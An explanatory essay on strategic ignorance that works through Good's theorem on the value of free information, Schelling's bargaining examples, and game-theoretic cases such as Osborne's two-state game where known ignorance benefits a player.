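# Strategic ignorance: when it pays to refuse free information for causal reasons

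## What must hold for free information to be worth having?

Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed because other people will then act in ways that benefit the uninformed person. Economists and game theorists study it in bargaining, contracts and markets. It is puzzling because of a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that someone who can learn a relevant fact for free before making a choice never expects to do worse by learning it. A second reason to refuse such a fact does not depend on how other people react.

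Ruth and Carl each have a closed box that holds either $100 or nothing. Each may look inside for free, and each declines. Ruth is about to bet with a rival on whether her box is full. The terms suit both of them as long as neither knows, and the rival will call off the bet if he sees her look. Carl has no rival, but yesterday someone gave him a personality test and then either filled his box or left it empty. Most earlier test takers who looked inside their boxes found nothing, while most who didn't look had the money. Carl knows that looking can't remove the money, but he declines because it would be a sign that the box is empty.

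Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count information as free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. This excludes consulting every accountant in town before filing a tax return. The agent must also neither enjoy nor dread the information for its own sake, which excludes a patient who cannot bear to hear a diagnosis. The value of information is the agent's expected utility when it will be informed before choosing, minus its expected utility when it will not. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Ruth and Carl both assign the information a negative value.

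### The theorem and its proof

Good wrote his three-page note to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only the jockey's name, and another given the jockey's name and much other evidence. Ayer asked why, if both probabilities are correct for their evidence, we should use the second when betting. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. He was not the first to see this. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms came across in 1986. Leonard Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 treatment.

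The proof takes a few lines. Let *s* stand for the possible facts, *a* for the acts open to the agent, *e* for the possible results of looking, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing *a* when *s* is the case. An agent that chooses blind picks the single act that is best on average:

Blind = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

An agent that looks first picks the best act for whatever result comes up, and results come up with probability P(e):

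Look = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) · u(a, s)

Since P(e) · P(s | e) is just P(s & e), and adding P(s & e) over all results gives back P(s), the two lines become:

Blind = maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s & e) · u(a, s)

Look = Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s & e) · u(a, s)

They now differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after adding up over the results. Call the best blind act *b*. The agent that looks can still do *b* whatever it sees, so its chosen act is at least as good as *b* for each result, and therefore in sum. The sum is strictly better if there is some chance of a result that would make *b* no longer best. Ahmed and Salow imagine a United States government that wants to maximise its citizens' total after-tax income. Picking the best tax regime for each state cannot leave that total lower than picking one regime for the whole country, since the government can always pick the same regime for every state.

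Their other example is a bet that pays $1 if the racehorse Red Rum wins and costs $1 if he loses. A tipster offers a free forecast, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Suppose the bettor would put Red Rum's chance of winning at 0.8 after a favourable tip and 0.4 after an unfavourable one, and that dollars measure utility. Without the tip, the bettor puts the chance at 0.6 and bets. With it, the bettor bets only if the tip is favourable.

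| Tip and race | Probability | Bet without the tip | Listen, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, wins | 0.4 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Favourable, loses | 0.1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Unfavourable, wins | 0.2 | +$1 | $0 |
| Unfavourable, loses | 0.3 | −$1 | $0 |
| Expected result | | +$0.20 | +$0.30 |

The tip is worth ten cents. Two times in ten it leads the bettor to skip a winning bet, and three times in ten to skip a losing one. If the two chances of winning had been 0.65 and 0.55, the bettor would have bet either way and the tip would have been worth nothing, the lowest value Good's theorem allows.

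Ramsey drew the same thing as a curve. The horizontal axis shows the probability of a win, and the vertical axis shows the expected utility of the best available act. For Red Rum, the curve is flat at zero up to a probability of one half and then climbs to $1. Such a curve can bend upwards but never downwards, because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each act. The tip changes the probability from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, where the curve is at 60 cents and zero. The average of these two values is 30 cents, which is higher than the curve's value of 20 cents at 0.6.

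All this holds in expectation, as judged before the agent looks. Even a true report can leave someone worse off. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which the day is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it rains. Going out averages 7, so an uninformed person stays in. Someone who learns that it won't rain goes out, expecting 10, but on a windy day gets 6 instead of the 8 from staying in. The chance to learn whether it will rain is still worth having, because it raises the expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

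### What the proof takes for granted

Nobody disputes the inequality, but it may not describe a given agent. Skyrms makes several of the conditions explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent faces the problem alone, so its act and the facts together determine what it gets. It also maximises expected utility and has a precise probability for everything relevant. The result can fail under some attitudes to risk, with imprecise probabilities, or when observations are too inexact to separate the possibilities.

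The agent also has to trust its later self. The formula for looking contains P(s | e), so the agent must expect to update by conditionalisation, which means that after learning *e* it gives each fact the probability it previously gave that fact on the supposition of *e*. It must also expect to choose the best act by those new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that his captor will put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly about the evidence and then picks the worst act available. Neither should want to look. Ulysses faced a similar problem. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he arranged to be unable to act on that belief. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists two related conditions for the theorem. One is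 dynamic consistency, roughly the requirement that earlier and later selves agree on what to do, and the other is a technical condition that matters only where there are infinitely many possibilities.

The agent must also neither value nor dislike knowledge for its own sake. The utility function u(a, s) does not include *e*, so an outcome is worth the same whether or not the agent foresaw it.

Finally, looking must not change the relevant facts. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Abbott repeatedly asks whether it is dry, and when they need it, Costello is certain that it is because he lit it earlier to make sure. *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss, 2026) gives another example. You can bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in it, and you can check today by starting the engine and reading the gauge.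 Running the engine burns petrol, so if the tank holds close to ten gallons, the check may harm your prospects more than the reading improves them.

Because of such cases, Pruss separates running an experiment from learning its result. He requires that running the experiment not change the value of any bet, and that the probabilities of the results be the same whether or not anyone learns them. Otherwise, he notes, learning the result might be evidence about what it was, or even cause it backwards in time. Carl's case fails the second condition.

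### Two ways for looking to change the odds

Act–state independence is the assumption that choosing to look does not change the probabilities of the facts on which the payoff depends. The proof relies on it implicitly by using the same P(*s*) for the agent who looks and the agent who does not. If those two should have different probabilities for *s*, the comparison is invalid.

This condition is easy to miss because the argument for looking seems to work without it. Pettigrew gives the argument in a form that goes back to Savage. If I look and learn that the box is full, I will be glad I looked, because I can choose accordingly. The same is true if I learn that it is empty. So I should want to look now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons in much the same way about an exam. He decides not to study because studying is wasted effort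 whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying changes it. Ruth would make the same mistake if she relied on Savage's argument and looked in the box, because her rival's decision to bet depends on whether she looks.

With Carl it is less clear that there is any mistake to make. "Changing the probability" of a fact can mean influencing whether it is true or gaining evidence about it. Studying raises the probability of a pass by helping to bring one about. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should also raise your probability that the next toss will be heads, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Looking into the box is likewise evidence about the money but does not affect it.

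The two main schools of decision theory disagree about whether to rank an act partly by what it indicates about facts it cannot influence. Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects, and for facts that the act cannot influence, it uses the same probabilities whichever act is under consideration. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had done them, so it uses the probability of each fact given the act. The rankings agree most of the time, since causes are usually evidence for their effects. They differ over symptomatic acts, which are evidence about facts they do not cause.

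Suppose that Carl can keep what is in the box or swap it for a sure $30, and that he may look inside before choosing. A full box holds $100. The box is full for 20 per cent of people who look and 80 per cent of people who do not, and Carl's other choices give no further evidence of what it holds. If he reasons causally, he assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whether or not he looks. Looking lets him keep a full box and swap an empty one, which has an expected value of 100p + 30(1 − p). Not looking has an expected value equal to the larger of 100p and 30, which is never more. At p = 0.5, looking yields $65 and not looking yields $50, so looking is worth $15. If he reasons evidentially, looking has an expected value of 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $30, or $44, while keeping the box unopened has an expected value of $80, so looking is worth minus $36.

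Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory as long as looking doesn't affect the relevant facts, but it fails in evidential decision theory even then. Skyrms showed both, using for the second an example in which someone is offered a peek under a box that a predictor has already filled or left empty. Pettigrew reports a sharper result that Michael Nielsen published in 2024, which is that within a broad family of theories, the theorem holds only for causal ones of a particular kind. Ruth's reason applies under either theory, because her looking has an effect and effects matter in both.

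Her situation is a game in the technical sense, meaning that the best choice for each of several people depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. What people do in a game depends on what they know about one another, and here it matters whether a fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student privately knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. If one student says so aloud, they all learn that the others know it too, even though no one learns anything new about the instructor.

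Suppose Ruth and her rival each stake $1, and a sponsor adds $2 if the bet goes ahead. Ruth guesses whether the box is full. If she is right, she takes the $4, and otherwise he does, so the winner gains $3 and the loser loses $1. When neither knows, and a full box is as likely as an empty one, each expects to gain $1, so the rival bets. If he sees Ruth look in the box first, he knows he would lose, so he refuses to bet and both get nothing. The information is therefore worth minus $1 to her. If he were bound to bet anyway, it would be worth plus $2, as Good's theorem leads one to expect. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes the same effect in games where one player can buy knowledge from an "oracle". When the price is too low, the other player switches to a safer strategy, and the would-be buyer ends up with less than if the oracle had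 not existed.

This can happen even if nobody walks away. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026) describes two investors who each back one of two firms. One firm will earn a profit of 1, but the investors don't know which, and they split the profit if both back it. With no information, each does best to choose at random, and their expected joint payoff is 3/4, because there is a 1/4 chance that both pick the losing firm. Suppose a free, truthful public announcement then raises one firm's chance of success to 2/3. In the only equilibrium in which both investors play alike, both back that firm, and their expected joint payoff falls to 2/3. An investor who used the announcement while the other kept choosing at random would expect 1/2, up from 3/8, but because both use it, each expects only 1/3. Plotted like Ramsey's curve, against the probability that the first firm succeeds,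 the joint payoff peaks at one half and dips at one third and two thirds. A lone decision-maker's curve cannot have a peak in the middle, because it never bends downwards. Full disclosure of the winning firm would have raised the joint payoff to 1.

The investors' loss may be a coordination problem that depends on which equilibrium one considers. If they could agree to back different firms, they would collect the whole profit with no information at all. But according to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), information can have negative value even when the game has a single equilibrium before the change and a single one after it, so the choice of equilibrium cannot explain every case.

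Another, older defence of the theorem, which Wheeler recounts as part of Bayesian lore, is that supposed exceptions merely conceal a cost of learning. On this view, one can say that lifting the lid costs Ruth a dollar. But the dollar is not a price for the information. She would lose nothing by lifting the lid if her rival stayed in, so she can find out what it will cost her only by working out what he would do on seeing her look.

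## How can a negotiator gain by being uninformed?

Ruth loses by looking because her rival can call off the bet. But in most negotiations both sides want a deal, and neither leaves just because the other is well informed. An informed negotiator may instead lose the ability to hold out. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and took the argument further in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

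One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to the only interested buyer. Suppose the seller would take $15,000 if he had to. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, but at least one of them would always accept a worse price, and the other knows it. If the buyer says he will go no higher than $17,000, the seller knows he would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house. If the seller holds out for $18,000, the buyer knows he would accept less. Each will give way only if he thinks the other won't, so the two valuations alone do not settle the price.

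Schelling argued that the advantage goes to whoever visibly cannot give way. He compared this to the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which is based on the fact that two people heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver realises this, she has to yield because only she can still prevent a crash. A negotiator who can no longer lower his demand puts the other side in her position, where it must either meet the demand or get nothing.

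### Being out of reach

A negotiator can lose the power to concede by making a concession too expensive or by giving up the authority to make one. He can also lose it if the news that would make him concede never reaches him.

Schelling imagines a society in which nobody can go back on an offer after adding "cross my heart". When people there bargain face to face, whoever makes the first such offer wins. If someone selling a house says "$19,000, cross my heart", they will get $19,000, because the buyer would rather pay that than lose the house.

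Now suppose they bargain by post, and an offer binds its author once he signs it. The seller is considering signing a letter that demands $19,000, but he knows the buyer is travelling and cannot receive mail. The buyer may already have signed an offer of $16,000, or may be about to. If he could read the seller's letter before signing, he would pay the $19,000 instead. Since he can't, the letter won't change his offer, and if he does offer $16,000, both will be bound to incompatible prices and there will be no sale. The seller therefore has reason to leave the letter unsigned and wait to hear from the buyer.

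The buyer in this story would give in if he read the letter, and he gains only because the seller knows he won't read it. Schelling adds that it may help not to know the other side's customs. If the buyer is a foreigner who doesn't know that "cross my heart" is binding, a seller who understands this will see that the oath won't move the buyer and that only the seller's own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

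Ignorance can also make it physically impossible to give way. Schelling asked people to imagine that two parachutists had landed in different places and had to meet quickly to be rescued, although both disliked walking. In one version, only parachutist A knew where the other was, and both knew this. Most people who answered as B stayed put, "enjoying their ignorance", while nearly all who answered as A walked the whole way. These answers make sense because B cannot walk to a place he doesn't know, so if A stays put as well, they may never meet. However, this was a questionnaire given to an informal sample, and the respondents didn't actually have to walk.

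Schelling thought a radio that could send but not receive would be even better. A parachutist with such a radio can announce where he is, say that he cannot hear any reply, and wait. Similarly, one spouse can settle a telephone argument about where to have dinner by naming a restaurant and hanging up.

### Threats that never arrive

The argument is even stronger for extortion, because an extortionist usually doesn't want to carry out his threat. Schelling points out that a racketeer cannot sell protection if he never finds his customer at home. Suppose a racketeer wants $100 from a shopkeeper for leaving a $500 window alone, and breaking it would cost him $10 in trouble and risk. If the shopkeeper hears the threat and believes it, she pays, and he makes $100 without touching the window. If he can't get the message to her, she won't pay whether or not he breaks the window, so he leaves it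 alone rather than lose $10.

A kidnapper likewise needs someone to receive his ransom demand. Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted might be impractical, that would confine all of a victim's interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that nobody who cared about the victim could bargain for his release. The law might not help someone already kidnapped, and might make things worse for him. Its benefit would come from deterring kidnappers who knew the rule in advance.

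In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, a woman suffers because she can be threatened. Angelo, who is ruling in the Duke's absence, holds a prisoner whom he plans to execute. He could also torture the man but has no reason to. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him. She refuses, and he threatens to torture her brother. Schelling observes that the possibility of torture became valuable to Angelo only once he had someone to threaten with it. The sister would have done better if Angelo had never learned who she was or had no way to speak to her.

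Governments and firms can shield themselves from threats by choosing who negotiates for them. Schelling describes two countries discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one of which wants to win a concession by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff. If the other country's delegates have no instructions about other goods, and cannot even take note of a proposal that mentions them, the threat has to wait for another occasion. Schelling points out that a business gains something similar by handing its unpaid bills to a collection agency, because the agency can pass demands to the debtors while the business hears none of their pleas or threats.

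### A demand game over $10

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, analyse a game that isolates the effect of not seeing the other side's demand. Suppose two players have $10 to divide. The first mover claims a whole number of dollars, and then the responder makes her own claim. If the claims total $10 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Before either player makes a claim, the responder decides whether she will see the first mover's claim. She cannot reverse the decision, and the first mover knows what she chose.

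The table gives the results for three of the possible claims, with the first mover's money listed first.

| | Responder claims $1 | Responder claims $5 | Responder claims $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover claims $1 | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| First mover claims $5 | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| First mover claims $9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

A responder who sees the claim picks her best reply to it. If the first mover claims $9, she does best to take $1, because asking for more would leave her with nothing. He can predict this, so he claims $9. He might even claim all $10, since she would then get nothing whatever she did and would have no reason to block him. Poulsen and Roos find an equilibrium of each kind, and the responder gets at most the smallest unit of money in both.

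If she cannot see the first mover's claim, she has to choose a column without knowing the row. Moving first then no longer helps him, because a claim of $9 would earn him $9 only by inducing her to claim $1, and it can't influence her if she can't see it. He has to guess what she will claim, just as she has to guess what he claimed, so the game is the same as one in which they write down their claims at the same moment.

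That game has many equilibria. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $10 is one, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and a player who asked for less would get less. In whole dollars there are eleven such pairs, including $5 each, $9 for the first mover and $1 for the responder, and the reverse. In a twelfth equilibrium, which Poulsen and Roos set aside as implausible, both players claim the full $10 and get nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own claim, because the other has claimed all the money.

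In some other equilibria the players choose at random, and one of these is particularly bad. Suppose each player claims $9 eight times in nine and $1 otherwise. Claiming $1 always succeeds, so it earns $1. Claiming $9 succeeds only when the other player claims $1, which happens one time in nine, so it also earns $1 on average. No other claim does better. Both players therefore claim $9 and get nothing in about 79 per cent of games. The responder does no better on average than if she had looked, and her ignorance costs the first mover almost everything.

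Ignorance removes the first mover's advantage, but it does not guarantee the responder a good outcome. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players will settle on $5 each, because that is the only plausible equilibrium that pays them equally. Schelling called such a conspicuous solution a focal point. He asked 40 people to write down claims to a shared $100 under the same rule, and 36 wrote $50. His respondents had equal roles, however, and being the first mover might seem to entitle someone to more. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that anything in a game's setting or history that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead people to expect it, and therefore to play it. In a society where the first mover customarily takes $9, a responder who couldn't see the claim would still be wise to ask for $1.

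If both do expect an equal split, the responder gets $5 without looking and $1 if she looks, so looking costs her $4. She loses only because the first mover reacts to knowing that she will see his claim. If he fixed his claim before he knew whether she would see it, looking could only help her. For instance, she could answer a claim of $3 by asking for $7, instead of asking for $5 and leaving $2 unclaimed.

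The game also shows why a radio that can only send is so useful. Suppose the responder tells the first mover, before he makes his claim, that she will ask for $9. If she will see his claim before making hers, he can ignore her and ask for $9 himself, because she will then prefer $1 to nothing. If she won't see his claim, her announcement is much harder to dismiss. She hasn't bound herself to it, and he may still doubt her, but if he believes her, he will ask for $1, and asking for $9 will then be her best choice.

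### Where the tactic fails

Schelling says that genuine ignorance can help a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. A seller who doesn't know that the buyer is away will sign his letter as usual, so a negotiator may have to make a show of being unreachable. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact, ignore jeers, and act as if they can't tell one rioter from another, so that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through. Pretending may be enough, but Schelling thought real ignorance might be best because it is more likely to convince.

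The ignorance also has to come before the other side commits itself to the threat, as Schelling points out. If the racketeer has already hired a man to break the window unless $100 arrives by Friday, and the shopkeeper then leaves town, the man breaks the window and both sides lose.

In 1957, striking railway workers in Japan stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. Schelling suggested that a train driver could respond by setting the engine to a crawl, climbing down in plain view and walking away, then reboarding further on. The strikers would have to move. They could counter by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced the driver that they had done so before he left his cab. If he had already left, they would be unable to move and nobody would be aboard to stop the train.

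Two negotiators who both use this tactic may deadlock. If a buyer and a seller are both beyond the reach of the post, each may sign a binding letter, and their offers may not match. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), who tested Schelling's claim in the laboratory in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, illustrate this with two people about to bump into each other on a crowded street. If one is distracted, the other has to step aside. A pedestrian could exploit this by staring at the ground on purpose, but if both do it, they will collide. Schelling noted that fear of such an outcome may stop people from committing themselves.

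Both sides must also have something to lose. Schelling points out that known ignorance brings no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. In such a game, a failed deal can't be bad for both players, so neither has a reason to make allowances for the other. Looking hurts Ruth only because the sponsor's money makes the blind bet worthwhile for both sides. Without the sponsor, she would expect to gain nothing from a blind bet, so she would lose nothing if she looked and her rival refused to bet.

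### Ignorance compared with a bet or a mandate

Most of the commitments that Schelling discusses leave the negotiator fully informed. The buyer of the house could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001 he would gain $3,999 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who has seen the contract can take $16,000 or keep the house. An agent might get the same price by showing that his board of directors has authorised at most $16,000, that he can't exceed his authority, and that the directors can't meet again for several months.

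Both of these devices fix a price. A buyer who merely can't receive messages hasn't fixed one, and in the $10 game a responder who relies on ignorance alone can only hope for an equal split. If, before the first mover spoke, she could bind herself to claim $9 and prove it to him, she would get $9 whether or not she could see his claim, so someone who can make such a commitment has less need of ignorance.

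But binding commitments are often hard to arrange. Courts may refuse to enforce the bet, and an agent may not have a board that happens to be out of session. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Hanging up a telephone requires no contract or court. It may also cause less resentment than a bet meant to force the seller to accept a lower price, which the seller might reject out of spite. Conrads and Irlenbusch suggest that someone who takes the better share without asking what the other person wanted can still say "I didn't know", and that this may partly excuse her even when she could easily have found out.

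The seller can try to counter each device in a different way. If the buyer has made a bet, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, since the third party will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. A buyer who is out of reach has no third party for the seller to approach, but the seller can send someone to find him. The buyer loses his advantage when he hears the news, so he has to stay out of reach until the seller has settled on a position.

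The buyer who is travelling misses good news as well as bad. If the seller grows anxious and drops his price to $15,500, the buyer who made the bet can accept at once, but the travelling buyer may already have signed an offer of $16,000.

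## Does ignorance pay only when others know of it?

The travelling buyer, Ruth and the responder in the $10 game all face someone who can tell whether they are informed. Often the other side can't tell, because a negotiator who says she hasn't read a report may have read it last night. Her gain from knowing a fact is then separate from her loss when others know that she knows it.

### Osborne's two-state game

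The economist Martin Osborne devised a small game that separates these two effects. Wheeler introduces it in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* with the example of used cars. A buyer who knows that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones may refuse to buy, for fear of paying a good car's price for a bad one. Dealers have responded by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which share the dealers' knowledge with customers. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

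Osborne's game has two equally likely states. The row player chooses T or B, and the column player simultaneously chooses L, M or R. The table lists the row player's payoff first. Osborne's payoffs include an adjustable number ε, which is 0.1 here.

| State and row player's choice | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
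| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The row player gets 1 from T whatever happens. He gets 2 from B if the column player chooses L, and nothing otherwise. Her payoff from L doesn't depend on the state, while the other two columns are guesses about it. A right guess gives her 1.5 times as much as L, and a wrong one gives her nothing. All her payoffs are a tenth as large if he chooses T as they are if he chooses B.

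Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If he chooses B, L gives her 2, while a guess gives her 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If he chooses T, L gives her 0.2 and a guess gives her 0.15 on average. She therefore chooses L whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he chooses B, and each of them gets 2.

Now suppose she learns the state and he knows that she has. She can guess right every time, and a right guess gives her more than L whichever choice he makes, so she never plays L. B would then leave him with nothing, so he chooses T and gets 1, while she gets 0.3. If she learns the state in secret, he still expects L and chooses B, so she gets 3 and he gets nothing.

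In a fourth case, she knows nothing but he wrongly believes she is informed. He chooses T, she chooses L, and she gets 0.2.

| What has happened | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| She is uninformed, and he knows it | 2 | 2 |
| She is informed, and he knows it | 1 | 0.3 |
| She is informed, and he thinks she isn't | 0 | 3 |
| She is uninformed, and he thinks she is informed | 1 | 0.2 |

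If he knows she has the information, her payoff falls by 1.7 and his falls by 1. Both players therefore want her to stay uninformed, and he would gladly help her prove that she is. In the $10 game, by contrast, the responder's ignorance takes money from the first mover.

Ignorance works here as a commitment to L. Savage defended free information by arguing that a person can always ignore what she has seen. The column player can look and still choose L, and if the row player believed she would, both would get 2. But once she has looked, she can get 3 by guessing, so he has no reason to believe it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* makes the same point about a firm that watches a competitor choose its output first and cannot credibly act as if it hadn't.

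### When nobody can see the peek

Suppose she can look at the state for free and he can't detect it. Looking raises her payoff from 2 to 3 if he chooses B and from 0.2 to 0.3 if he chooses T, so she looks. He foresees this and chooses T, so he gets 1 and she gets 0.3, as if she had looked in front of him. She would have preferred to have no chance to look. Promising not to look doesn't help, because she would break the promise if he believed it, and if he didn't, keeping it would leave her with only 0.2.

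But he doesn't need to be certain that she is ignorant. If he thinks there is a probability *q* that she has looked, B gives him 2(1 − q) and T gives him 1, so he prefers B as long as *q* is below one half. She gets the 2 because he believes she probably hasn't looked, and real ignorance matters because it is usually the easiest way to convince him of that.

Imperfect checks may therefore be enough. Suppose he notices some fraction of peeks before he chooses, and plays B unless he notices one. She then gets 3 if she peeks unnoticed, 0.3 if he notices, and a sure 2 if she doesn't look. She does better not to look if he notices more than about 37 per cent of peeks. Even then, the good outcome isn't guaranteed. If he expects her to look and chooses T regardless, she gains 0.1 by looking, so she looks, as he expected.

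Charging her for the peek also helps her. At any price above 1 she never looks, so he chooses B and each gets 2. At a price below 0.1 she always looks. At prices in between, both must randomize. If he were sure to choose B, she would look, and if she were sure to look, he would choose T and the peek would no longer be worth its price. In equilibrium she looks half the time, and he chooses B just often enough to leave her indifferent between looking and not looking. Her expected payoff is twice the price of the peek, so cutting the price from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers her payoff from 1.6 to 0.8.

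Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, find a similar problem in an ordinary sale. A buyer doesn't know what an object is worth to her. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The seller names a single take-it-or-leave-it price. If she learns the exact value and he expects her to, he charges 0.5, and she gains 0.125 on average.

She can do much better with a particular partial test, provided the seller can see that she is using it, though he doesn't see the result. The test spreads her estimates so that he earns about 0.2 from any price within a certain range. He is therefore willing to charge the lowest price in that range, also about 0.2, and at that price she always buys. Since the object is worth 0.5 on average, she gains about 0.3. Roesler and Szentes showed in 2017 that no other test is better for the buyer.

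This arrangement is no longer an equilibrium if the seller can't see what the buyer is learning. At a price of 0.2, she would want to know whether the object is worth less than that, so that she could decline it. Knowing would be worth only about 0.02 to her, but the seller can expect her to find out. The partial test can still be part of an equilibrium, but only at a price that leaves her no reason to learn more. That price is about 0.715, because the test already tells her whether the value is above or below it. Her gain then falls to just over 0.04.

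When learning is free, full learning is also an equilibrium, and both sides prefer it. But Ravid and colleagues prove that when learning has a cost, the equilibria approach the bad one as that cost shrinks towards zero. The partial knowledge that is best for the buyer when the seller can see it is therefore the worst when the seller can't. Ravid and colleagues suggest that this may be why experienced traders get better prices than novices even where the relevant facts are easy to look up, since experienced traders already know those facts and novices still have to learn them.

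### Is it really the information that hurts?

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt, which is to compare the equilibria of two different games. The two games in Osborne's example differ in what both players know, because when the column player is informed about the state, the row player knows that she is. Neyman argued for comparing the two situations within a single larger game. He proved that if only one player's information becomes finer, meaning that she can tell apart possibilities she previously couldn't, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

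Suppose that in Osborne's game a lottery decides whether the column player sees the state. The row player knows the odds but not the result, so he has to make the same choice either way. If the lottery informs her one time in four, he chooses B, and she gets 2 when uninformed and 3 when informed. If it informs her three times in four, he chooses T, and she gets 0.2 when uninformed and 0.3 when informed. At either set of odds, she is better off when she sees the state.

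The general reason is Good's theorem. If the other players act the same way whether or not she is informed, she can treat their behaviour as one more fact about the world, and the theorem applies to her as it does to someone deciding alone.

Her loss of 1.7 therefore combines two changes, and in either order the harm comes from the change in what he believes. If she first learns the state in secret, her payoff rises from 2 to 3, then falls to 0.3 when he finds out. If he instead becomes suspicious while she is still ignorant, her payoff falls by 1.8, then rises by 0.1 when she looks.

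Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) sums up Neyman's result as saying that information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it. In the lottery, the row player may strongly suspect that she has it, but she is still protected because his suspicion is the same whether or not she does.

The result doesn't change Ruth's decision, because she can't learn what is in the box without changing her rival's beliefs. It also explains why undetectable peeking is so hard to resist. Looking in secret can only help her, so everyone expects her to look, and that expectation hurts her.

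A traffic example in *Value of information in noncooperative games* shows how much the private and shared effects can differ. In it, 4,000 commuters drive between the same two points by one of two routes, each with a 45-minute road and a road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. With half the drivers on each route, the trip takes 65 minutes. A new four-minute link between the routes lets a driver use both roads that can become congested. If the link is open and everyone knows it, everyone takes it, and the trip lengthens to 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes.

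Now suppose the link is open on only one day in ten. Without news, nobody risks the detour, and the trip always takes 65 minutes. If everyone gets accurate news, the average rises to 66.9 minutes, because the trip takes 19 minutes longer on days when the link is open. But if only one driver hears that the link is open, that driver gets through in about 44 minutes, saving 21.

### Games in which information is safe

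Schelling observed that known ignorance brings no advantage in a zero-sum game. A player can always ignore information, so having it never lowers her guarantee, which is the highest average payoff she can secure even if the others' choices are the worst possible for her. In a two-player zero-sum game, her opponent gains exactly what she loses, so he holds her to that guarantee. Her equilibrium payoff therefore equals the guarantee, and information can't lower that payoff either.

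In Osborne's game, the payoff the column player can guarantee herself rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when she learns the state. Her equilibrium payoff still falls, because it had been far above that guarantee. The row player had his own reasons for making the choice that suited her, and he no longer has them once she knows the state.

In *Ability and knowledge*, Gossner (2010) explains that a player who knows more has more strategies, since she can do everything she could do before and can also make her choice depend on the new fact. Gossner also proved the converse, that if some players have more strategies in one game than in another, one can represent the difference as a difference in what they know. This makes it less surprising that refusing information can work like the commitments in Schelling's examples, since both remove options.

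Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give a zero-sum example in which it matters who is told. One can picture it as a game between a guesser and a hider, who each pick left or right. If both pick left, the hider pays the guesser $1. If both pick right, the hider pays $1 only if a coin tossed beforehand landed heads. Otherwise he pays nothing.

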